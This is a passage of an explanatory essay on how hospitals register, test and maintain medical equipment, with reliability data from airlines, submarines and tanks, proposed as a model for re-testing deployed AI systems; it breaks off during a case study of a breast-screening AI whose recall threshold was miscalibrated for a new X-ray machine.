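# Hospital equipment maintenance as a model for re-testing AI systems in use

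## How hospitals register, test and maintain their equipment

An infusion pump pushes a drug or another fluid into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse has chosen. Before a new pump is used on a patient, a hospital technician numbers it, enters it in a register and tests it. While the pump is in use, technicians inspect it on a schedule, test it again after repairs and record what they find. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also test their products, but much of that testing happens before release. What would it mean to maintain a released AI system the way a hospital maintains an infusion pump?

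Some medical imaging specialists already propose treating medical AI as equipment, and the idea could extend to AI systems outside medicine. The comparison requires an accurate account of what hospitals do, including the parts they dispute or neglect. Practice in the United States is well documented. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and hospitals must meet its conditions to receive Medicare payments. Inspectors, whom CMS calls surveyors, visit hospitals to check that they do.

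The surveyors' manual lists the condition on equipment as A-0724. The regulation behind it is a single sentence requiring a hospital to keep its facilities, supplies and equipment at "an acceptable level of safety and quality". CMS gives the detail in its guidance on that sentence. The present approach dates from a memo, CMS's *Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2013). The full text followed two months later in CMS's *Revised State Operations Manual (SOM) Hospital Appendix A* (2014), and the version now in force is CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026). Most of the wording stayed the same between 2014 and 2026, but "must" became "should" in several places.

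### The register

An equipment register lists every item in use, with its identity, version, location, owner and test history. CMS calls it an inventory and expects it to cover everything from ventilators to lifts and generators, including leased items. CMS says a well-designed register records each item's identification number, manufacturer, model and serial numbers, description, owning department, service provider and date of acceptance. It also records the location of any item that normally stays in one place.

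With the model and serial numbers, a hospital can find every machine affected by a recall, and with the name of the owning department, a technician knows whom to ask for each one. CMS does not list the software version, which a software engineer would look for, but hospitals may add any fields they find useful. CMS also allows a single entry for a group of inexpensive items, such as "15 vacuum cleaners".

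Compiling a complete list of devices is hard. Until the rules changed, many hospitals could leave low-risk devices off the list. In the trade magazine 24×7, Stephen Grimes and Jillyan Morano describe how Care New England, a group of four hospitals around Providence, Rhode Island, then had to find them all. The group had 13,500 devices and 11 engineers and technicians, and outside contractors did some of the work. Staff counted small items such as flowmeters by type and location instead of one by one. Some departments had their own lists, and technicians also walked the wards looking for devices that nobody had listed.

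Inspectors still find incomplete equipment registers. The Joint Commission is a private body whose accreditation CMS accepts as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions. *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards*, by one of the Commission's surveyors (Bernstein, 2026), ranks incomplete registers sixth among the ten most common equipment failings of 2025. The missing items were of the kind that is easy to overlook because hospitals have so many of them, such as blood-pressure gauges and patient scales.

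### Testing before first use and after big changes

An acceptance test checks, on site and before first use, that an item meets limits agreed beforehand. The manufacturer has presumably tested the machine already, but a factory test cannot catch damage in transit, a wrong setting or an accessory that does not fit. CMS wants the hospital to check performance and safety. The technician records the machine's performance at this point as the baseline for later tests.

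The same guidance calls for a new test after any major repair or upgrade, regardless of when the machine was last tested. A machine that passed in January and received a new circuit board in March would need another test, because the January result does not establish how it performs with the new board.

In 2014 CMS wrote that hospitals "must" carry out these tests, but its 2026 guidance uses "should". The change probably has little practical effect, because CMS kept "must" in the next sentence, which covers the inspection, testing and maintenance of all equipment. A hospital has a little more room to argue about a particular item, but the softer verb seems unlikely to excuse an untested ventilator. Hospitals did not always comply even with the stricter wording. Equipment in use with no record of a first inspection was seventh on Bernstein's list for 2025, and his examples include a CPAP machine,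 which keeps a sleeping patient's airway open.

### The manufacturer's schedule and four ways to treat a battery

After equipment is accepted, the default way for a hospital to comply is to do the maintenance the manufacturer recommends, at least as often as recommended, and to keep both the recommendations and its own records on file.

This rule is convenient for inspectors because it gives them a document to check against, but the evidence behind that document can be thin. In interviews by Lower (2014), also for 24×7, Jonathan Gaev of the ECRI Institute, a non-profit that studies medical technology, noted that manufacturers need not show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any evidence for the schedules they set. Manufacturers also rarely revise a manual when technicians find a better procedure. Service contracts can also be expensive. Karen Waninger, who ran the equipment department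 at a hospital network in Indianapolis, was paying $750,000 a year in service contracts for a single type of surgical device at three hospitals. According to Grimes and Morano, some manufacturers treat their maintenance instructions as proprietary and release them only to hospitals that pay for the documents and for training.

CMS distinguishes four strategies for deciding when to maintain equipment and explains each using a battery as the example.

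Preventive maintenance means inspecting, adjusting or replacing parts at set intervals, whether or not a fault has appeared. For example, a hospital might replace a device's battery every year, or after a set number of uses or running hours. CMS acknowledges that some of this work is unnecessary at the time it is done, and says the aim is reliability rather than saving money.

Under predictive maintenance, staff monitor the condition of equipment and service or replace it just before its performance would drop. In the CMS example, a hospital has found through monitoring that its batteries' capacity usually stays at or above the required level until well after the manufacturer's recommended replacement date, so it replaces them a year after that date.

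Reactive maintenance means running equipment until it breaks. For example, a hospital replaces a battery only after the device has failed. This is acceptable if a failure has little effect on anyone's health or safety and a replacement is available.

Reliability-centred maintenance accounts for the consequences of failure and the conditions of use. CMS gives a hypothetical example of two defibrillators of the same model (machines that deliver an electric shock to a failing heart). One is kept in an ambulance, where crews use it often and charge it from an unstable power supply, and the other is kept at a nursing station. The hospital changes the battery in the ambulance's defibrillator more often.

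How a hospital should maintain a battery depends on what it knows about how batteries fail and on what happens to a patient when one does. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Framework for Fleet Sizing and Replacement Age*, a paper on intensive-care ventilators, counts condition-based and predictive maintenance as kinds of preventive maintenance. It also cites case studies in which ventilator failures fell significantly after hospitals introduced routine preventive work. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses "preventive maintenance" more narrowly, which is useful because it separates scheduled maintenance from maintenance prompted by evidence of need.

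### Critical equipment and hidden failures

No hospital has the staff to give every device the same attention, so CMS singles out "critical equipment", whose failure would put a patient or staff member at risk of serious injury or death. Its examples are ventilators, defibrillators and surgical robots. Hospitals must mark this equipment clearly in their registers, and it makes up most of the sample that inspectors check.

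How dangerous an equipment failure would be depends on where the machine is used as well as on its type. CMS gives the example of a slightly miscalibrated scale, which may do no significant harm in a clinic for adult outpatients but could have very serious consequences in intensive care for newborns, where small errors in weight can mean large errors in dose. Hospitals also have to consider how many people a fault would affect, because even mild harm is a concern when it affects a great many patients.

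For very low-risk equipment, a hospital may set a maintenance interval as loose as 12 to 24 months, or rely on a "sweep", in which staff sample the devices in a department and ask users whether they work. Users can miss faults, however. A scale that reads 3% low still lights up, settles and shows a number. A fault like this, which users do not notice in ordinary work and only a test reveals, is called a hidden failure. CMS wants hospitals with their own maintenance schedules to explain how they would detect a loss of performance that staff cannot see, such as miscalibration.

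A test for hidden failures depends on the accuracy of the measuring instrument, so CMS also requires hospitals to keep their test tools, including software, reliable. Suppose a flow meter reads 5% too high. If a pump should deliver 100 millilitres an hour but delivers 95, the meter will show 99.75 and the technician will pass the pump. Worse, a technician who trusts the meter may adjust accurate pumps throughout the building to match it. Hospitals may use a different brand of test tool from the one the manufacturer names, provided it gives equivalent results.

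### Departing from the manufacturer's schedule

In December 2011, CMS told inspectors that hospitals could change how often they did the maintenance a manufacturer specified, but not the maintenance itself. For critical equipment, they could change neither. Lower reports that Binseng Wang, a clinical engineer and prominent critic of the policy, put its cost at between $1 billion and $5 billion a year. At Grande Ronde, a 25-bed hospital in Oregon, a technician was about to spend $5,000 on a flow meter because a ventilator manual specified it, although his colleagues had used the meter before and disliked it. The profession's main association compiled 244 pages of data on evidence-based maintenance and presented its case to CMS. In December 2013, CMS conceded most points, and the technician dropped the purchase.

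Alternate equipment management (AEM) is a documented programme under which a hospital maintains some equipment in its own way. Someone with suitable technical training must make the decision, using a maintenance history and a risk assessment. The history can come from the hospital's records or a credible outside source. The risk assessment covers how staff use the device, what would happen if it failed, and whether a spare is available. The hospital must then follow its own schedule strictly and keep checking that performance has not fallen. If a device fails, the hospital investigates whether the alternate schedule caused the failure.

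A hospital has to sort failures by cause to learn anything from them. Grimes and Morano recommend three categories. Some failures come from wear, the physical deterioration of a part with age or use, and regular testing or timely replacement could have prevented them. Some are spontaneous, and no reasonable inspection schedule would have predicted them, so more frequent maintenance would not have helped. The rest have causes outside the device, such as the way people use it. Only failures from wear are evidence that maintenance is too infrequent. If they rise after a hospital lengthens the interval between maintenance checks, the new interval is too long.

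Several years of service records at Care New England suggested that about 60% of the equipment could move to AEM with no loss of safety. Grimes and Morano expected support costs and staff numbers to roughly double without that option. These findings call for some caution because Grimes was an executive of the company that ran the equipment department under contract, and the records came from that company's own database. Still, a multi-year service history is much more than most manufacturers publish to support their schedules.

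Three classes of equipment are excluded from AEM, and some of these exclusions are better justified than others. The exclusion of new equipment is the easiest to justify, because a hospital needs experience with equipment before it can use that experience to depart from the manufacturer's schedule. George Mills, then the Joint Commission's director of engineering, explained at a 2014 conference covered by 24×7 that equipment counts as new when nobody has usable knowledge of it, whether from hospital records, public data or vendors. How much history is enough remains vague, which the technician at Grande Ronde complained about.

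The rules for imaging equipment are less clear. CMS reads a separate condition on radiology services as requiring the manufacturer's maintenance. Gaev told Lower that his institute had looked for a federal law requiring this and found none for any class of equipment. In November 2013, about 30 signatories, including the American College of Radiology and an imaging industry group, lobbied CMS in a letter about the coming guidance. Radiation cannot fully explain the exclusion of imaging equipment, since CMS told Mills that the exclusion also covers ultrasound, which emits none.

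For medical lasers, CMS notes that the FDA requires manufacturers to give purchasers a maintenance schedule and service instructions. This explains why hospitals can always get the instructions, but not why they may never improve on them. Wang saw nothing inherently more dangerous about lasers than about other equipment, and argued that any serious problem with hospital maintenance would have appeared by now. That argument is reasonable for faults that are obvious when they occur, but much weaker for hidden failures, which by definition go unnoticed until somebody tests for them.

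### What inspectors look for in 2026

The Joint Commission's written rules on equipment became much shorter on 1 January 2026. According to its list of changes, the Joint Commission deleted or merged its separate requirements for a written register, for the identification of high-risk items and for checks before first use. It also removed the explicit requirement that hospitals complete 100% of scheduled maintenance. A single sentence now requires hospitals to keep essential equipment in safe operating condition. Under a note in the Joint Commission's *Requirement Revisions Related to NFPA Codes and CMS CoPs* (2026), effective from 1 March, hospitals must also document their inspection, testing and maintenance according to either the manufacturer's recommendations or an AEM programme.

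In practice much less has changed. Under the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* for 2026, surveyors still check that the register is complete and clearly marks critical equipment, and that the hospital tested all equipment before first use and after major repairs or upgrades. Joint Commission staff told Arnett, the chief editor of 24×7, that a department ready for inspection under the old rules would be ready under the new ones. They said hospitals' most common problems were incomplete registers or risk categories and overdue maintenance.

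The Joint Commission no longer requires hospitals to run daily, weekly and monthly quality checks on their scanners, a change that matters for the comparison with AI. Hospitals used to face citations for missing these checks, a failure that ranked eighth on Bernstein's list. The checks are constancy tests, which are short repeated tests of whether performance is still close to the baseline. Hospitals may continue them if they find them useful, and must still have a medical physicist carry out the full annual evaluation. But a fault that develops the week after an annual evaluation can now go unnoticed for most of a year without the hospital breaking a Joint Commission rule.

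### One pump, from delivery to retirement

When a new infusion pump arrives, for example, a technician enters its manufacturer, model, serial number and owning department in the register and sticks a numbered label on the case. The location field may stay empty, because pumps travel with patients. The hospital then decides how much a failure would matter. *Precision and reliability study of hospital infusion pumps*, a systematic review, classes the devices as high-risk and warns that poor maintenance makes the delivered volume uncertain. There is a strong case for classing a pump as critical if it will deliver powerful heart drugs in intensive care.

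The next step is the acceptance test. A hospital can run much the same tests on the first day as it will later run for maintenance, and keep the results as its baseline. For example, the maintenance routine in SIGMA's *Service Manual* for its Spectrum pump includes a visual inspection and checks of the keyboard, the sensors that detect a blockage above or below the pump, air-in-line detection, memory, flow-rate accuracy, the power adaptor's electrical safety and battery capacity. It also includes a check-off sheet.

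The flow test shows why a baseline is useful. Suppose the technician sets a pump to 100 millilitres an hour and collects the fluid for half an hour. The pump should deliver 50 millilitres. It delivers 49.5, which is 1% low, and passes because the limit is 5% either way. Two years later it delivers 48, which is 4% low, and passes again. Comparing the second result with the baseline shows that the pump is drifting towards the limit, which the two passes alone would not show.

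The comparison is valid only if the conditions are similar. SIGMA warns that the flow rate can change with the thickness and temperature of the fluid, the height of the bag, back pressure in the line, and the use of tubing that is unusually stiff or of an incompatible brand. A pump with no fault can therefore deliver the wrong dose because someone has changed the tubing.

Once the pump is on a ward, it is due for preventive maintenance on a schedule, but staff do not always send it in. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* describes an institution where staff complained in 2016 that pumps broke down often and took too long to repair. The engineering department hired more people, stocked more parts and bought more pumps, which raised costs without solving the problem. Units also sometimes kept pumps they thought were working instead of sending them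 in for routine maintenance and updates. This makes sense for nurses, who cannot use a pump while it is in the workshop, but it means that the pumps most likely to miss a test are the ones whose users have noticed nothing wrong.

The pump's blockage sensor may fail and need replacing, or the manufacturer may issue new software. After a major repair or upgrade, the pump goes through its tests again before it returns to a patient. Recalls also interrupt the schedule; infusion pumps accounted for 10 of the FDA's 32 medical device recalls in 2020. After some years, the hospital's records may show that this model's batteries outlast their recommended life, and the hospital may then move the pump to an AEM schedule that replaces them later. The hospital takes the pump out of service once it is judged unsafe or no longer suitable for its purpose. This can happen while the pump still works, for example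 if the manufacturer no longer supplies parts.

### Models, versions, drift and wear

Comparing an AI system with the pump requires a few terms from computing. A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends largely on many numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through an automatic procedure called training, which adjusts them step by step until the program does well on a large collection of examples. A model has fixed weights if training has stopped and the weights stay the same from one use to the next. A copy of the model's file then stays identical to the original, however many people use it.

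A version is a particular set of weights together with the software and settings around it. The settings can matter as much as the weights. If a hospital's AI tool flags X-rays that score above a threshold, moving the threshold changes which patients a doctor calls back, even if the weights stay the same. Developers can also replace a version without changing the product's name. Evaluation before release means testing a version before its intended users get it, typically by running it on cases with known answers or by having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It resembles the manufacturer's factory test more than the hospital's acceptance test because it usually takes place somewhere other than where the system will be used.

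Drift is a change over time in how well an AI system performs, whether its inputs, its surroundings or the system itself has changed. Wear is the physical deterioration of a part with age or use. Fixed weights do not wear out, but a system that uses them can still drift if its inputs or surroundings change. Similarly, the pump with the wrong tubing gives the wrong dose even though it has not deteriorated. How closely drift resembles wear matters for the timetable, because the case for replacing a battery every year assumes that old batteries fail more often than new ones, and airlines found from their own records that most parts do not fail more often as they age.

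## The airline study that found most parts do not wear out

Maintenance engineers long assumed that equipment becomes less reliable as it ages, so more frequent overhauls would reduce failures. Airlines were among the first to doubt this. SUBMEPP's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, a paper from the US Navy office that plans submarine upkeep, dates the doubt to 1961, when a task force of airlines and the federal aviation regulator reported that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics".

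By the end of the decade, United Airlines had data to support this. Its analysts studied how failures varied with age across a wide range of aircraft parts and found that most had no age at which failures rose sharply. The results appeared only in civil aviation reports for about ten years, according to *The Effects of Equipment Age on Mission-Critical Failure Rates* (Peltz, Colabella and colleagues, 2004), a RAND study of army tanks. They reached other industries when two United engineers, Nowlan and Heap (1978), published them in a book, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. The US Department of Defense sponsored the book (catalogue number AD-A066579) as a guide for military equipment. The term "reliability-centred maintenance", which CMS now applies to hospital batteries, comes from the book's title.

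### Six curves of failure against age

To draw one of these curves, an analyst divides the service life of one type of part into age bands. For each band, the analyst counts the parts that were working at the start and calculates the share that failed before the end. If 200 pumps reach five years of service and 10 of them fail before six, the failure rate for that year is 5%. The count has to exclude pumps that failed earlier, because including them would make older pumps look safe when there were just few left to fail.

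Nowlan and Heap sorted the curves into six shapes. WBDG, an online guide to designing and running buildings, lists the share of items on each curve, along with the shares from Broberg's 1973 Swedish study of aircraft and a 1982 US Navy study of surface ships.

| Failure rate as the item ages | United Airlines (Nowlan and Heap) | Swedish aircraft (Broberg) | US Navy ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| High when new, then low, then a sharp rise in old age (the "bathtub") | 4% | 3% | 3% |
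| Flat or slowly rising, then a sharp rise in old age | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Steady rise with no sharp change | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, a quick rise, then flat | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Flat throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then falling to a flat level | 68% | 66% | 29% |

Failure becomes more likely with old age only in the top three rows, which hold 11% of United's items. Some of these items become steadily more likely to fail, with no particular age at which an airline should retire them. Only 6% of all items had a marked wear-out zone, so the 11% figure overstates the case for an age limit. The most common curve, with 68% of items, shows failures peaking just after installation and then becoming less frequent.

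These are percentages of item types, not of failures, and writers often confuse the two. WBDG, for example, writes that random failures made up 77–92% of all failures in the three studies. Zabawski (2018) makes the same mistake in *Failure probability curves*, a magazine column for lubrication engineers. A part on the early-failure curve may still fail mostly in middle age, because it spends most of its life there.

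In Peltz and colleagues' summary, whether an item tends to wear out depends on how many ways it can fail. A simple part usually has one dominant way of failing, and if that is wear, the failures cluster around a similar age. The same is true of a complex item with one dominant weakness. Other complex items can fail in many ways, each with its own timing, and an overload can break them at any age, so their overall failure rate stays roughly flat as they get older.

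Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on an age limit would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the limit. An overhaul under such a policy also puts new parts and workmanship into a machine that was past its early failures, and WBDG warns that this often raises the overall failure rate by bringing such failures back.

### Submarines, tanks and the limits of aircraft data

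Aircraft figures may not apply to other equipment, and the Navy column supports this concern. A marked wear-out zone appeared in 20% of the Navy's items, compared with 6% of United's. SUBMEPP attributes this partly to corrosion at sea. It explains the Navy's low share of early failures by the fact that crews run equipment in thoroughly before it enters service, so many early failures happen before anyone starts counting. The gap between ships and aircraft therefore reflects both physical differences and when counting starts. SUBMEPP warns against accepting any of these percentages outside the context of the original study, so a hospital should not assume that 11% of its own equipment wears out.

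SUBMEPP's data cover 52 types of submarine component, from the ship's whistle to turbine generators. After their early years, 71% settled into a steady rate of random failure. Another 17% failed at a steadily increasing rate as they aged, and 12% wore out at an identifiable age. The share with some form of ageing, 29%, is more than twice United's. The components that ran steadily and then wore out suddenly were all valves or worked like valves, which fits the idea that simple parts wear out and complex ones mostly do not.

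These results depend on the thresholds the analysts chose, and "no ageing" here means too little ageing to act on. The analysts counted a component as steadily ageing only if its failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. SUBMEPP points out that at that slope a failure rate would take 33 years to climb from 10% a year to 20%.

SUBMEPP's method also makes some sudden wear-out look gradual. One component, a desurger, contained a rubber bladder whose failures rose markedly at 133 months. The jump was clear when analysts reset the component's age after unplanned repairs as well as scheduled overhauls, but it looked gradual when they reset the age only after scheduled overhauls. Most of SUBMEPP's analyses counted only scheduled overhauls, so the 12% figure is probably too low.

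Zabawski raises the more basic problem that nobody can tell an early-failure curve from a bathtub curve until some of the parts have reached old age, and cautious operators replace them before then. Failure rates for some of the parts in United's 68% might eventually have risen. SUBMEPP accepts that nobody can project a curve beyond the ages in the data, but offers a partial answer. The Navy had extended many overhaul intervals in the early 1980s, and most of the components that showed no wear-out had once been on intervals half as long. Wear-out had not appeared in the extra years, so the old limits were too short. The data do not show how much further the Navy could extend the intervals.

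The Navy used such findings to cancel overhauls. Its maintenance plan for Trident submarines, for example, required crews to replace the hydraulic cylinders on torpedo tubes every 160 months. After finding no relation between the cylinders' age and their failures, an engineer deleted the requirement, which avoided $2.3 million in costs over the life of the submarine class. Crews continued the regular pressure tests and timing checks, which can reveal a deteriorating cylinder early enough to repair it.

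A study of tanks provides better evidence that age matters. Peltz and colleagues analysed maintenance records for 1,567 of the US Army's M1 tanks from April 1999 to January 2001. They counted the failures that put a tank out of action and allowed for how far each tank had driven and where it was based. Failures rose by about 5% for each year of age, plus or minus 2 percentage points. Compounded over 14 years, an increase of 5% a year means an old tank fails about twice as often as a new one, with a range of about 1.5 to 2.6 times.

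This is less of a contradiction than it looks. Much of the increase came from cheap, simple parts that wear out. The expensive parts could fail in many different ways, and age affected them less, much as Nowlan and Heap would have predicted. A doubling over 14 years is serious for an army, but the rise was smooth, so it does not suggest a particular age for an overhaul.

The estimate has its own weaknesses. The analysts compared tanks of different ages over a short period and did not follow individual tanks through their lives. They had no earlier repair records, so they knew the age of each tank but not of its parts. An old tank with a new transmission counts as old, which could hide some of the ageing. The newer M1A2 also had different electronics from the older M1A1, and for some systems the analysts could not fully separate the effects of age and model.

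### When replacing a part by age helps

Engineers describe these curves with a hazard rate, h(t). This is the rate at which items of age t fail, counting only those that have survived to that age. An item that has reached age t will fail within a short further time Δt with a probability of about h(t) × Δt. A common formula for the hazard rate is the Weibull form, which takes its name from the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull:

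h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The scale η (eta) is the age by which 63% of items have failed. The shape β (beta) determines how the hazard rate changes with age. If β = 1, the exponent is zero and the hazard rate is 1/η at every age. The hazard rate rises with age if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1.

Replacing a working part sets its age back to zero, so it helps only if a new part is less likely to fail than the one it replaces. The probability that a part of age a fails within the next s years is

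1 − exp[(a/η)^β − ((a+s)/η)^β]

Suppose η is 10 years, and a technician is deciding whether to replace a part that has worked for five years. The risk of failure over the next year is:

| β | If the technician fits a new part | If the old part stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.7% |

With β = 3, replacing the part almost eliminates the risk. With β = 1, the technician spends money on a new part and the risk stays the same. With β = 0.5, the new part is about four times as likely to fail as the one it replaced.

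Age-based replacement makes sense only if β is above 1, but that is not enough. SUBMEPP also requires that most items survive to the proposed age limit, since otherwise the limit protects very few of them. If a failure would not endanger anyone, the replacement must also pay for itself. A single Weibull curve can only rise, fall or stay flat, so describing a bathtub-shaped curve takes more than one.

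Widely scattered lifetimes do not prove that a part doesn't wear out. WBDG cites a test in which 30 identical ball bearings ran until they failed. Their lives varied so much that WBDG considers any time-based schedule useless. But among parts with β = 2 and η = 10 years, one in ten fails before 3.2 years and one in ten lasts beyond 15.2 years, yet the hazard rate doubles between years 5 and 10. Scatter makes a schedule wasteful because technicians throw away many parts with years left in them, but the waste may be worth it for a cheap part whose failure could kill somebody.

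Hospitals also have reasons for age limits that have little to do with wear. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Framework for Fleet Sizing and Replacement Age* compares 12 options for a hospital's ventilators. It ranks replacing a fleet of 45 machines at nine years first, and replacing the same fleet at 15 years second. The criteria include cost, availability in a crisis, obsolescence, staff satisfaction and ease of procurement. The top ranking was sensitive to the weight on cost and to the qualitative scores, so nine years is hardly the physical lifespan of a ventilator.

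### Testing for failures nobody notices

When a part's hazard rate is flat, replacing it on a schedule does not help, but testing it on a schedule still can. Nowlan and Heap recognised four kinds of scheduled task. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs that it is about to fail, rework it before an age limit, discard it before an age limit, or inspect it for failures that the crew has not noticed. Reworking or discarding parts by age helps only if they wear out, while inspecting for hidden failures is useful even if age has no effect.

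Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a year, and a technician tests the device every T years. The device works just after each test. By time t after the test, the probability that it has failed unnoticed is 1 − e^(−λt). The average of this probability from one test to the next is the share of time the device spends in undetected failure:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2, because the device has a probability of about λT of failing between two tests. If it does fail, it fails on average halfway through the interval and stays broken for the other half.

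A device that fails once in ten years on average (λ = 0.1) and is tested yearly spends 4.8% of its time broken without anyone knowing. A device that fails twice a year on average (λ = 2) would spend 57% of its time in that state with yearly tests and 8% with monthly ones. Monthly tests would also reduce the more reliable device's figure from 4.8% to 0.4%, but that is a small improvement for 11 extra tests a year. The best interval therefore depends on how often failures occur and how much harm they do, and it need not depend on the device's age.

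Testing the device more often shortens the time between a failure and its discovery, but does not change the failure rate λ.

The formula assumes that failures occur at the same rate at every age, and that the test catches every failure and causes none. It also assumes that testing and repair take no time, that the repaired device works, and that between tests nobody notices a fault and no fault clears up by itself.

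The assumption of a perfect test matters most. Suppose again that λ = 0.1, but the yearly test cannot detect one failure in ten. Those failures stay in the device indefinitely, and after ten years the probability that it has one is 9.5%. The probability that it has a detectable failure averages only 4.4%. Running the same test every month would still not find the undetectable failures, so by then a hospital would gain more from a better test than from more frequent testing.

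The formula may also not hold if failures cluster just after installation or repair, as on the early-failure curve. A test straight after the work will then find more failures than a test on an arbitrary date, so CMS's call for new tests after major repairs makes sense.

The weights of AI systems do not wear out, so hidden failures are a more promising argument for re-testing than wear is. If a model drifts and its users do not notice, regular tests can shorten how long they rely on the drifted model. Somebody would first have to measure how often such drift occurs.

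### What scheduled checks find in hospitals

Hospital records can show how many faults scheduled checks find. It is much harder to show how many failures the maintenance prevents.

*Two Different Maintenance Strategies in the Hospital Environment* (Sezdi, 2016) describes 589 older, high-risk devices at Istanbul University's medical faculty. The hospital had done no preventive maintenance before the study. When technicians tested the devices, 126 (about one in five) failed. The faults included overheating incubators, leaking blood-pressure gauges and weak defibrillator batteries. Some failures were not hidden, since at least 32 of the devices did not work at all and a user could probably have discovered this by trying to use them.

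Sezdi then tested whether maintenance helped two types of device. Technicians inspected 86 defibrillators and 52 electrosurgical units, which cut and seal tissue with an electric current. They repaired faults, replaced batteries before they ran out and lubricated the defibrillator paddles. Six months later they inspected the devices again and found fewer faults. The hospital's own staff could fix all but a few problems, which included synchroniser faults in two defibrillators.

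The maintenance may well have made these devices more reliable, but Sezdi's before-and-after comparison cannot establish this because it had no group of devices that went without maintenance. Even if maintenance prevents no failures, a second inspection should find fewer faults than the first, because technicians have already repaired the faults that had built up. Suppose devices fail unnoticed at a rate of 0.1 a year and nobody has tested them for three years. The first test will find 26% of them broken. If technicians repair them all, a test six months later will find 5% broken, although the failure rate has not changed.

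Counts of reported faults can mislead in the opposite direction. When Sezdi's hospital introduced a maintenance programme for its ventilators and gamma cameras, users reported more faults in their daily checks and fewer during work. Sezdi suggests that users had ignored some of the faults they saw before the programme. A hospital that looked only at the daily reports might have concluded that its ventilators were getting worse.

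At the other extreme, a machine in Miami that treats skin cancer with low-energy X-rays passed every radiation test from July 2021 to December 2024 (Lee, Romaguera and colleagues, 2025, *Initial three‐ and half‐year machine performance assessment of a superficial radiation therapy*). Staff compared its radiation output with a baseline on every treatment day, and again each month with a different detector, allowing a difference of 3% either way. Once a year they also measured the absolute output, with a limit of 3.5%, and those measurements were within 1.3% of the baseline.

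Three and a half years without a failure on one machine is weak evidence of a low failure rate, and so a weak argument for fewer tests. Even a machine with a constant failure rate of 0.86 a year would have a 5% chance of going that long without a failure. At that rate, a machine tested only once a year would spend about a third of its time in undetected failure, compared with about 0.1% if it were tested daily. The Miami record therefore cannot show that the daily tests are unnecessary. The tests also never caught anything, so the record cannot show that they prevented any harm.

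Studies of "evidence-based maintenance" cover far more equipment. Technicians code what they find at every repair and scheduled check, and the hospital adjusts its maintenance to fit the pattern of findings. Iadanza, Gonnelli and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence-based medical equipment management*, took their codes from Binseng Wang, the critic of CMS's 2011 policy. There are separate codes for failures that a user could see but did not report, failures that are still developing, and hidden failures that only special test equipment would reveal. The researchers applied the codes to five years of records for 13 classes of equipment in the operating rooms and intensive care units of Careggi University Hospital in Florence. They had to leave out 14% of the data because the reports lacked detail about what had happened.

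Most scheduled checks found no problem. For defibrillators in 2016, 93% of checks found no problem, 4% found a battery failure and 3% found a developing failure. These figures account for all the checks, so no fault was coded as a hidden failure. Across the 13 classes, the average share of checks that found any fault ranged from zero to about 4%.

Checks may find nothing because the equipment rarely develops faults that a check would reveal, in which case they may be a waste of time. But they may also find nothing because earlier maintenance removed the faults in time. Evidence on batteries, which accounted for 60% of defibrillator repairs in 2015, suggests that maintenance makes a difference. Iadanza and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang's group in which hospitals with more frequent scheduled maintenance had fewer battery failures. Hospitals also differ in their staff, their brands of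 equipment and how hard they use it, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the schedule.

The Florence researchers also found no clear overall correlation between age and failure, and concluded that age did not seem to matter much for maintenance policy. But the pattern differed between classes of equipment. Defibrillators needed 0.2 repairs a year in their first two years and 1.3 a year between the ages of five and ten. The rate for electrosurgical units rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. The rate for ventilators peaked between five and ten years and then fell, possibly because the hospital had already scrapped the worst of the old ones. These counts include calls where the technician found nothing wrong, which made up 19% of the total. Still, Nowlan and Heap would have expected age to matter for a device that depends on its battery, because the battery is a dominant weakness. A single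 conclusion about the age of all hospital equipment is likely to miss that effect.

A hospital could learn more by assigning similar devices at random to short and long maintenance intervals, and later giving all of them the same test. None of these studies did this. Hospitals with alternate equipment management programmes do something similar when they lengthen an interval and watch whether failures from wear increase. But this compares devices with their own past, when they were younger and conditions on the ward may have been different.

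## A breast-screening AI disrupted by an X-ray software upgrade

An AI tool's results can drift even when its weights stay the same. At a breast-screening service in Scotland, the X-ray machines received a routine software upgrade, and an unchanged AI tool then flagged about three times as many women for further tests.

NHS Grampian, the public health service for the Aberdeen area, invites women aged roughly 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two trained readers examine each woman's images, and a third settles disagreements. They recall about 5% of women for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen used Mia, a commercial tool made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, to analyse the images of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia scores each woman's images from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a threshold.

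The researchers used old images, so Mia's scores did not affect anyone's care, and they already knew which women had cancer. Some of them worked for Kheiron, which also supplied the thresholds, but university data scientists did the evaluation in a secure system that the company could not access.

### Two faults in one threshold

Kheiron had fixed Mia's threshold at 0.1117 before the study. At that setting, Mia would have recalled 26,671 women (47.7%), while the human readers recalled 2,774. It would have caught 438 of the 450 cancers that routine screening found, but a tool that recalls nearly half of all women is of little use to a screening service.

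Mia ranked the women well. Given one randomly chosen woman with cancer and one without, it would give the higher score to the woman with cancer about 95% of the time. But its threshold was wrong for Aberdeen's machines, a Hologic model called the Selenia Dimensions, which is the kind of fault an acceptance test is meant to find. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

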